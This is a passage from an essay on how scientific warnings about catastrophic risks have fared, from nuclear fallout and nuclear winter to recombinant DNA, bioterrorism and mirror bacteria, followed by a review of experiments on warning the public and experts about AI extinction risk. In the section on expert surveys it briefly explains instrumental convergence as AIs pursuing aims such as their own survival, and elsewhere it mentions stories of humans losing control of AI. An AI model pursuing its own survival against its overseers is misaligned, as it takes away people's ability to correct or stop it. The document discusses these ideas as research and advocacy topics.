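In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Researchers also found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, in milk and children's teeth. Groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) demanded an end to testing, and the chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures. Publicity brought personal attacks. TIME's *How Sane the SANE?* described Pauling as a "longtime supporter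 of Communist-line fronts".

Scientists also worked more quietly. From 1957, American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, and in 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret tests. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Glenn Seaborg, who had been a member of Franck's group in 1945, attended the signing in Moscow as head of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

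Scholars disagree about what deserves the most credit. The historian Lawrence Wittner emphasises protest, while the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives more weight to contacts between scientists. Others point to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened the American and Soviet governments, and to the two governments' shared wish to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

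These explanations are compatible. Public anger helps explain why governments wanted to end fallout in particular. The experts had shown that countries could detect above-ground tests from a distance, but the two sides couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty left those out and they continued. The protest movement shrank once people stopped worrying about fallout in their milk, even though both arsenals kept growing. A law on chatbots for children could similarly reduce concern about AI.

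### Nuclear winter

In the early 1980s, scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could chill the planet. Much of the evidence on how they spread this warning comes from a 2019 study by Schoch-Spana and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. After 44 interviews on biological risks, the team interviewed 20 more people in April and May 2018 about earlier warnings: seven about nuclear winter, seven about bioterrorism and six about climate change.

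Most of these 20 people had done the original research or helped to publicise it. They know what the scientists intended and what happened to their careers, but they are less reliable on whether the warnings worked, because they have an obvious reason to think so. The people who discussed nuclear winter were also looking back more than 30 years. The team found some interviewees through other interviewees, who may share their opinions. It also picked three risks that had all become widely known, so the study could not include a warning that everyone ignored.

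The idea of nuclear winter grew out of research on dust and smoke. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues concluded that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight. Soon afterwards Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from burning forests and industry could affect the climate after a nuclear war. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, then modelled the effect on a computer.

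In their model, smoke from burning cities spreads around the Earth within one to two weeks and absorbs sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. After a war of several thousand megatons, light could fall to a few per cent of its normal level, and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Crops would fail, and people could starve in countries that no bomb had hit.

Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked for NASA, which threatened to cut their research funds for fear of antagonising the Reagan administration. One interviewee recalled that a NASA administrator phoned him the night before a conference in 1982 and told him not to present his results. Another lost a Defense Nuclear Agency grant because his work supported the nuclear winter theory. Some researchers got money from foundations instead. The phone call came before Sagan had said anything in public, so publicity can't have caused all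 the official hostility, and staying out of the press would not have guaranteed the scientists a fair hearing.

Sagan, who was famous for his television series *Cosmos*, described nuclear winter on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. A two-day scientific conference in Washington began the next day, but the TTAPS paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December. By then the public knew about nuclear winter and associated it with Sagan's opposition to nuclear weapons.

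Other scientists complained that Sagan had gone to the public before peer review was complete and chosen the most extreme results. The main TTAPS scenario assumed a war of 5,000 megatons. A companion paper by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues assumed 10,000 because they "wished to impress decision-makers". One of the Johns Hopkins interviewees thought that Sagan's prominence "automatically made people suspect" the theory, though he also gets much of the credit for making it known.

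Waiting eight weeks for the paper would have done Sagan little harm and removed one of his critics' best complaints. Waiting for scientists to agree would have taken years. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in Foreign Affairs that the effects would be more like a "nuclear autumn". The TTAPS model had left out the oceans, which hold heat and keep nearby land warmer. Thompson and Schneider's model included them and produced much milder cooling.

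They still expected the effects on the climate to be serious, but the dispute made the theory look doubtful. A newspaper reader could easily have taken "autumn" to mean that the danger had passed. Meanwhile, participants in a series of international workshops increasingly agreed that the basic theory was sound. Toon and the meteorologist Alan Robock have since calculated that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause famine around the world.

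The theory of nuclear winter gave countries outside the Cold War a new reason to care about a war between the superpowers. One interviewee remembered the alarm among delegates at the United Nations in 1989 when they heard what such a war could do to their own countries. Another interviewee, from the medical field, thought that ordinary people reacted more strongly to the idea of a bomb on Boston or New York than to a slow famine. People who already expected nuclear war to kill them had little reason to be more frightened by its effects on the climate.

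### Nuclear winter and the INF Treaty

Supporters of the nuclear winter warning often cite the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Schoch-Spana and colleagues, he told Reagan at a 1988 meeting that nuclear winter had influenced his decisions on nuclear weapons. In a 2000 interview he called the scientists' models "a great stimulus" to act. This is unusually direct evidence that a scientific warning reached a leader. But he was explaining his decisions in hindsight, and a leader may prefer to credit science and conscience rather than a weak economy.

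The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, is the agreement people most often connect with the nuclear winter warning. It eliminated land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had proposed giving up the main missiles of this kind in November 1981, two years before Sagan's article. The Soviets rejected it and walked out of the talks in November 1983, a few weeks after the article appeared, because American missiles had begun to arrive in West Germany. The warning therefore can't explain Reagan's proposal, though it might help explain why Gorbachev later accepted it.

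Gorbachev had several other reasons to do so. The American missiles could hit Soviet targets within minutes, military spending was straining the economy, and he wanted better relations with the West to help his reforms at home. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had also shown him the harm radiation could do even in peacetime. In the West, huge protests against nuclear weapons had begun before people outside a few laboratories had heard of nuclear winter.

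The INF Treaty also did little to prevent a nuclear winter. Sagan wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger one, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads. The treaty left them with tens of thousands of warheads. Its terms make more sense as a settlement of the dispute over missiles in Europe than as a response to climate models.

The warning about nuclear winter reached policymakers in Washington but did not change their plans. In 1985 Reagan told a newspaper that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no victors, and mentioned that volcanoes had once brought snow in July. The Pentagon accepted that a nuclear winter was possible, but concluded that this strengthened the case for its existing policies, including the missile defence programme that Sagan opposed.

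Gorbachev may not have needed the publicity to hear the warning. Soviet scientists ran their own climate models and discussed the results with the Americans by satellite link during the Washington conference in 1983. One of the Soviet participants, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, later advised Gorbachev on arms control and could have passed on the warning even without the Parade article. However, worldwide attention may have encouraged Soviet scientists to study the problem and their government to let them talk about it.

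## What warnings about dangerous biology achieved

Physicists who worried about the atomic bomb had to persuade the government that owned it. The biologists who learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s worked in university laboratories and could stop the riskiest experiments by persuading one another. People who warned about bioterrorism twenty years later had no such control and needed politicians to act.

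### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In 1973, scientists at a research conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of a new technique, recombinant DNA. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off one of his own experiments after a colleague objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines. They announced the letter at a press conference, so newspaper readers heard about the pause at roughly the same time as most biologists. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause.

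About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited a few lawyers and about 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. This let the scientists argue in front of reporters without press coverage during the meeting. They decided that most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for the riskier ones, and that a few should be postponed. The NIH worked these ideas into guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976.

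The organisers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which probably helped the participants agree within four days. They had also invited nobody to speak for the people living near the laboratories. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, so private companies could ignore them.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, Cambridge residents packed City Hall for a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Some Harvard biologists opposed the plan, and a local weekly had published an exposé. In the recording used in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, including him, were laypeople.

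Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a board of residents to study the question. Cambridge Day describes seven members with no experience in biological research, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides.

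In December the board agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. Vellucci still wanted to extend the ban by 90 days, but the council extended it by 30, Dalton reported at the time in *DNA, Eventually*. In February 1977 the council wrote the board's conditions into law. Vellucci had fought for a complete ban, but The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that he voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous.

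The dispute delayed some experiments by about seven months instead of the planned three. It didn't affect the less risky research or delay the federal rules, which already existed. Harvard was still building its laboratory anyway.

In exchange, the city got broader rules, which covered any institution in Cambridge that used the technique, whoever paid for the work. The city also set up its own biohazards committee. When the Swiss-based company Biogen announced plans for a Cambridge plant in 1980, the council called the board back to consider commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Biogen came, and Cambridge grew into one of the world's largest biotechnology centres. People often credit the city's clear rules, though companies already had an obvious reason to settle near Harvard and MIT.

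The extra rules probably didn't make anyone much safer. Further research suggested that scientists had overestimated the danger, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. The better argument for the Cambridge review is that it settled a bitter dispute on terms that both the scientists and their most determined opponent could accept. Cremer and Kemp hope for something similar from citizens' assemblies, though the Cambridge review board might never have existed without the angry public hearings that came first.

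Public attention achieved less in Washington. Members of Congress introduced bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. For years, biotechnology companies faced binding rules on this work in Cambridge but not in most other American cities.

### Bioterrorism before and after the anthrax letters

In the early 1990s, US officials learned of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and United Nations inspectors then uncovered another in Iraq. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 12 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, after failed attempts to use biological agents.

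Doctors and public health officials had mostly left such threats to the security services. In 1998 D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a centre at Johns Hopkins University to argue that doctors and health officials should be involved. Its staff briefed officials, wrote medical recommendations and helped run Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which senior figures responded to a simulated smallpox attack on the United States.

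The people Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed about this period remember it as a struggle. Members of Congress wanted to know how a threat affected their own districts, and few understood the biology. One interviewee could hardly get an appointment with senior congressional staff before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but members of Congress began calling him the day after.

Within weeks, somebody posted anthrax to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. An interviewee thought the letters had done more to raise awareness than all of his own work. By early 2009, the US government had authorised $57 billion for biological weapons prevention and defence, according to Leitenberg's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009).

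The interviewees may be underrating what they achieved before the anthrax letters of 2001. President Clinton already took the subject seriously, partly because he had read *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 thriller about a biological attack on New York. In January 1999 he proposed spending about $1.4 billion on defence against chemical and biological attacks. Leitenberg also lists Dark Winter among the influences on Vice President Dick Cheney, who drove the Bush administration's emphasis on bioterrorism. The early briefings had already helped a few leaders understand the threat when the letters gave Congress a reason to fund a response.

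A crisis can also bear out a warning but come from a different source than the warning emphasised. The experts had mostly described foreign terrorists, but in 2008 the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory for 27 years. Ivins died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attack was a reason to watch insiders more closely. Much of the new money instead paid for more research on dangerous agents, which gave more people access to them.

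Some public health experts also thought that officials, once persuaded to act on the risk, spent the money badly. Leitenberg contrasts the about $1 billion for anthrax vaccines and drugs with shortages of ordinary childhood vaccines and with the 36,000 Americans who died of influenza in an average year.

### The al-Qaeda memo

Warnings about bioterrorism are also the best-known evidence for an attention hazard. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, state as fact that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Bostrom put it more cautiously, which matters because the claim depends heavily on one document.

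In late 2001 a Wall Street Journal reporter bought two computers in Kabul that had apparently come from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. One held a message dated 15 April 1999 to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda's weapons programme began the following month.

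Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, draws the strongest conclusion from the memo of any scholar. He argues that "severely overheated" American discussion of bioterrorism specifically provoked al-Qaeda's efforts, and that if terrorists ever succeed, the people who spread the alarm will deserve much of the blame. He was arguing against biodefence spending he considered wasteful, but he quotes the memo accurately.

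René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna are more careful in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. They suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington. A photograph of the broadcast was allegedly found in Afghanistan. One of the experts interviewed by Schoch-Spana's team called the broadcast "transformative" for public awareness, so it may have impressed both the public and al-Qaeda.

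Pita and Gunaratna also report a rival explanation from former CIA director George Tenet, who thought Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack had prompted al-Qaeda's interest. News of a real attack would have reached al-Qaeda even if American experts had kept quiet. Both accounts could be true, since the attack led to many of the warnings.

Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda was already looking for weapons of this kind:

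- It tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, according to Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty.
- Al-Qaeda's weapons specialist had been working independently before the formal programme began, according to the Long War Journal (2005).
- A month before the memo, Sharaf-al-Din (1999), in *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons*, reported that defendants before an Egyptian military court had confessed that bin Laden's followers already had such weapons. Nobody has verified this, and confessions in such a court deserve little trust.

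Leitenberg dates the start of al-Qaeda's work on anthrax to 1997. The warnings may therefore have steered al-Qaeda, which already wanted to kill on a large scale, towards biological weapons as an additional method.

Al-Qaeda's programme achieved very little. It started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist complained about the lack of money and failed to obtain a dangerous strain. Harmouch, who runs a security consultancy, writes that al-Qaeda did obtain anthrax strains, but Leitenberg examined an official report making the same claim and thought it was wrong. The American invasion of Afghanistan ended the work in late 2001.

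Zawahiri wrongly believed that the weapons were easy to make. Governments with large budgets and expert staff had struggled with them, and Aum Shinrikyo had failed despite its wealth. The warning that they were easy to make was false, so strictly speaking it was not an information hazard. But speakers who exaggerate the ease of an attack to make politicians listen also make the attack more attractive to terrorists. An accurate warning would have carried less of that risk.

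The memo is good evidence that an enemy leader noticed public warnings and took them as a recommendation. It can't show that he would have missed the idea otherwise, and the harm in this case was small. The case favours private briefings in one respect, since al-Qaeda couldn't have watched a meeting in Cohen's office. Lewis and colleagues cite a graver precedent, in which Japan took the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on biological warfare as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful. Japan went on to develop them and use them in China. But governments could hardly have agreed to such a ban in secret.

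### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. The scientists feared that immune systems might not recognise it and that few natural enemies could consume it, so it might spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They thought that building one was at least a decade away and asked researchers not to attempt it.

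The group began with the people whose behaviour it most needed to change. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project. She and other synthetic biologists tested the argument privately with specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity before making it public. They published a short article and a technical report of about 300 pages on the same day, so sceptics could check the reasoning at once, unlike Sagan's first readers.

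The authors asked scientists to stop trying to make the organism and funders to refuse to pay for it. Newspapers covered the story immediately, but the authors asked the wider public only to join the discussion about what to do next. Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Singapore during 2025.

Publishing the warning revealed to any government or terrorist group that a mirror bacterium might make a terrible weapon. But researchers had talked openly for years about building mirror cells, so the idea was already public, and without a warning laboratories would have kept working on it unaware of the danger. The risk of publishing was also lower because making a mirror bacterium would take years of work by some of the world's best laboratories. Lewis and colleagues argue that spreading hazardous information is riskiest when many unsophisticated people could use it, and safer when only a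 few highly capable ones could, because those few would probably work it out for themselves.

Institutions responded quickly, though mostly with statements. Scientists who met at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, called on others not to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund such work. These measures bind almost nobody, and in January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that the world still had no coordinated plan. Researchers continued to argue about which steps towards a mirror cell should be off limits.

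Several biologists stopped working towards mirror bacteria after hearing about the dangers, whereas early warnings about AI helped to inspire companies that build it. The biologists had less to lose. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can make those without a living mirror cell, and the scientists who gave the warning didn't ask them to stop. No rival was close to making a mirror cell, so nobody could argue, as Altman did about Google, that somebody worse would get there first. Telling the builders first works best when they can give up the dangerous part without losing much and believe that others will too. Nobody yet knows whether the restraint will last once a mirror cell becomes easier to make.

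### Advice for the next warning

The Johns Hopkins team turned its interviews into advice for policy advocates, which the university's Center for Health Security published in *Center for Health Security makes recommendations for heightening awareness and motivating action* (March 2019). The advice rests on what experienced people thought had worked, and the team didn't test it on officials or the public. It also treats the two groups much alike, although some of it suits one far better than the other.

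One recommendation is to talk about pandemics instead of "global catastrophic biological risks", a phrase that some interviewees found awkward and hard to translate. This is good advice for reaching the public, particularly since COVID-19 arrived within a year. It's less helpful with officials who write detailed rules about which experiments to allow, because they need to know exactly what the danger is. Someone who hears "pandemic" will probably think of influenza and may buy vaccines, which wouldn't stop a laboratory from making a new pathogen.

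Presenting the problem as solvable works best with officials, because they control many of the solutions. Interviewees who had warned about bioterrorism described the danger, then gave a short list of things to do, a method they called "hurt 'em and heal 'em". Legislators liked this, especially when the list related to their own state or district. A citizen can do much less about an engineered virus. Climate campaigners' examples of what people can do included recycling, which makes the problem feel manageable but hardly affects the climate. An honest suggestion for the public is usually a specific policy to support.

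The third recommendation is to show that spending on rare catastrophes also brings benefits today. Better disease surveillance, for example, helps in an ordinary influenza season. A health minister can use this argument to justify the spending to the finance ministry, and it may matter even more in poor countries that already struggle with everyday diseases. Voters can appreciate the spending too, if they see the benefits. But the argument works only for preparations. A ban on mirror bacteria won't make anybody healthier this year, so its supporters have to defend it by the catastrophe it might prevent.

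Schoch-Spana and colleagues also advise against relying on the most extreme scenarios, which they fear could make people feel helpless. They prefer serious but manageable ones. That may be sensible in a first meeting with a legislator, who can ask about the worst case later. It is harder to justify in a public campaign if its organizers privately expect something much worse, because most of the audience will never get the chance to ask.

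## Experiments on warning the public and experts

Other researchers have run experiments, mostly about AI, to test how warnings affect the people who hear them. The participants were thousands of members of the public and about a hundred AI experts.

None of the experiments followed a warning through every step of the worked example, from belief to a change in the law. Most either tested only belief or asked people what they would do. Someone can also believe that AI might cause human extinction without worrying about it much.

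### Changes in belief

People tend to think human extinction is more likely just after reading or watching a warning about AI. In an early study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants the public to know about such dangers, had 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands read an article or watch a video about the risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did. Participants also listed the events they thought might wipe out humanity. On average, 40 per cent of them moved AI up the list or added it after the article or video.

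The study had no control group. Participants answered the same questions just before and just after the warning, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The study recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One reader pointed out that its American users are unusually liberal and educated.

The study also asked about military involvement in AI, which bears on the fear that warnings could start an arms race. A voter who learns that AI may become powerful enough to kill everyone might want the army to get it first. However, support for military involvement didn't rise, and people who had become more aware of the danger widely favoured government regulation. This is mildly reassuring, but a study of 500 people could miss a small rise, and someone who dislikes military AI may still want their country to stay ahead of China. The study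 also didn't test ministers and generals, who are the people most likely to start a race.

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study of 100 Americans who each read one of four short texts. The whole survey took about three minutes, and 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading. Wilson concluded that public concern is easy to influence. But he asked people how much the text had changed their minds, which encourages polite answers, and 20 of them were his friends and family. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI seemed to work best, though the differences between the texts could easily have been due to chance.

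### Concern about present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none. The control group makes the study much better evidence than a survey that only compares people before and after a warning.

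The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently lower people's ratings of present harms. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for having made many comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. The third experiment was larger and found no drop.

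The results answer only a narrow version of the complaint, because people can rate both kinds of harm highly while the two still compete for news coverage and funding. Merve Hickok was describing that competition when she complained that money for the AI safety debate had drawn attention away from civil rights. The questions also asked what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter, so strictly speaking they measured beliefs about harm rather than worry.

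### Newcomers and experts

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 audience members gave before and after the event.

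They asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
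| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before.

The 20 per cent of experts who lowered their estimates were two of the ten. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time. The other eight didn't change their answers, which is more telling, and probably happened because they had heard the arguments before. The experts had as much room to raise their estimates as the newcomers did, since they hadn't started with higher ones.

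The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before Soares spoke was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The study had no control group, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from hearing a persuasive speaker in person. Soares also helped to write the study. People reported their earlier familiarity only after they had heard him.

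*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports an experiment on specialists. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly published machine-learning researchers, and 111 took part. They rated statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", read one of four texts chosen at random, then rated the statements again. Three texts warned of danger: an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction.

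The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result makes a large effect unlikely, at least among researchers who answer surveys about AI safety.

Field suspects that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. In the survey, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come before the knowledge.

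Podcast interviews suggest a deeper reason why a short text might fail: it can explain a disagreement about AI but can't show who is right. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction, the optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. The paper also mentions an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts exchanged arguments for months and barely moved closer together.

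This makes it harder to warn experts first and let them persuade the government. Campaigners may do better by introducing officials to the many experts who are already worried than by trying to persuade the rest. Most legislators know little about AI, so they may react more like the newcomers at Harvard. But newcomers are also less able to spot a weak argument, and some might return to their earlier view after an hour of listening to LeCun.

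### Which dangers people say would move them

Campaigners also want to know which warnings make people act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages in October 2025 about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets.

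Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth.

A forced choice shows only which messages people prefer to others. Even if all 18 had made everyone eager to act, one would still have come last. The study had no control group that saw no message, and participants didn't have to do anything afterwards. The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations. They argue in the paper for mobilising the public around everyday worries, so they had a stake in the result.

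Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why warnings about extinction are weak. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes overwhelming, and they struggle to connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. The message test can't show whether any of these explanations is right. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case because it influenced public opinion. They respond that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that is the reason, warnings about AI may become more persuasive after a serious accident.

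A British trial also found that extinction was a weak message. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab tested how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay doesn't give separate figures for each message.

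Social Change Lab also wants to help campaigners. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised advice to at least two advocacy organisations. It therefore has a reason to hope that some message works, but no obvious reason to hope that messages about the environment work better than messages about extinction.

The two studies used different methods in different countries, so their similar results on extinction carry some weight. Their results differ more on what to say instead. Messages about jobs ranked first in the American test, which had no messages about the environment, but scored only 58 in Britain. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans cared deeply about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, which gives them little reason to write to Congress. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion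 that predicted action, and people get angry more easily about a data centre that raises their electricity bill than about a machine that hasn't been built.

A campaign can warn about more than one danger. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI. Engagious found that both groups responded well to a story that began with present problems such as jobs and data centres, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with possible catastrophes. But the tests had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the ending increased or reduced the support gained by the beginning.

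### From agreement to action

People often say they will act and then don't. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 about AI, automation and jobs. Almost 43 per cent said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3 per cent signed when given a link to the petition website.

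About 7 per cent of the people who said they would sign the petition did. The worked example assumed that 25 per cent of the viewers who made the risk a priority would act. At 7 per cent, the video would produce 140 letters instead of 500, and its gain would fall from 1.0 point to about 0.3, less than the assumed harm from side effects. People who really care about extinction might follow through more often than people who tick a box in a survey, but writing a letter takes more effort than signing a petition.

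In an experiment within the survey, some people first read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but it had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues couldn't link the actual signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows only how the statements affected intentions.

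Experiments on other political causes show a larger gap between agreement and action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to British adults about petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The 14,779 participants could then sign the real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two studies, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

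Different approaches did best at increasing agreement with a petition and at getting people to sign it. When the chatbots concentrated on facts about the issue, support for the petition rose more than under most other approaches, but signing rose by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight approaches in the second study. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the methods raised it by 23.7. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition, although the conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed.

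If warnings about AI work the same way, a campaign that explains the danger may persuade sceptics but get few of them to act. It might get more letters by asking people who are already worried to do something specific. But the facts still helped, and the researchers compared too few approaches to rule out a moderate link between agreement and action. They also paid people to talk to a chatbot for seven minutes, which is much more attention than most campaign videos get.

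The table shows what these studies measured. A dash means that a study's main results don't cover that outcome.

| Study | Belief | Concern | Salience | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Chance of extinction | – | – | – |
| Wilson | – | Change that people reported themselves | – | – |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Likelihood and impact of harms | – | – | – |
| Kestin and Soares | Chance of extinction or lasting loss of power | – | Whether the risk should be a global priority | – |
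| Field | Views on AI and its dangers | – | – | – |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | – | – | – | Which messages would prompt it |
| Social Change Lab | – | – | – | Willingness, and a real petition |
| Battiston and colleagues | – | – | – | Willingness, and total signatures |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Support for other causes | – | – | Real signatures and donations |

The salience column has only one entry, and it is a weak measure. At Harvard, 93 per cent of people agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they weren't asked whether they would give up anything else for it. A politician would learn more from a question that made people choose whether to prioritise AI or the cost of living.

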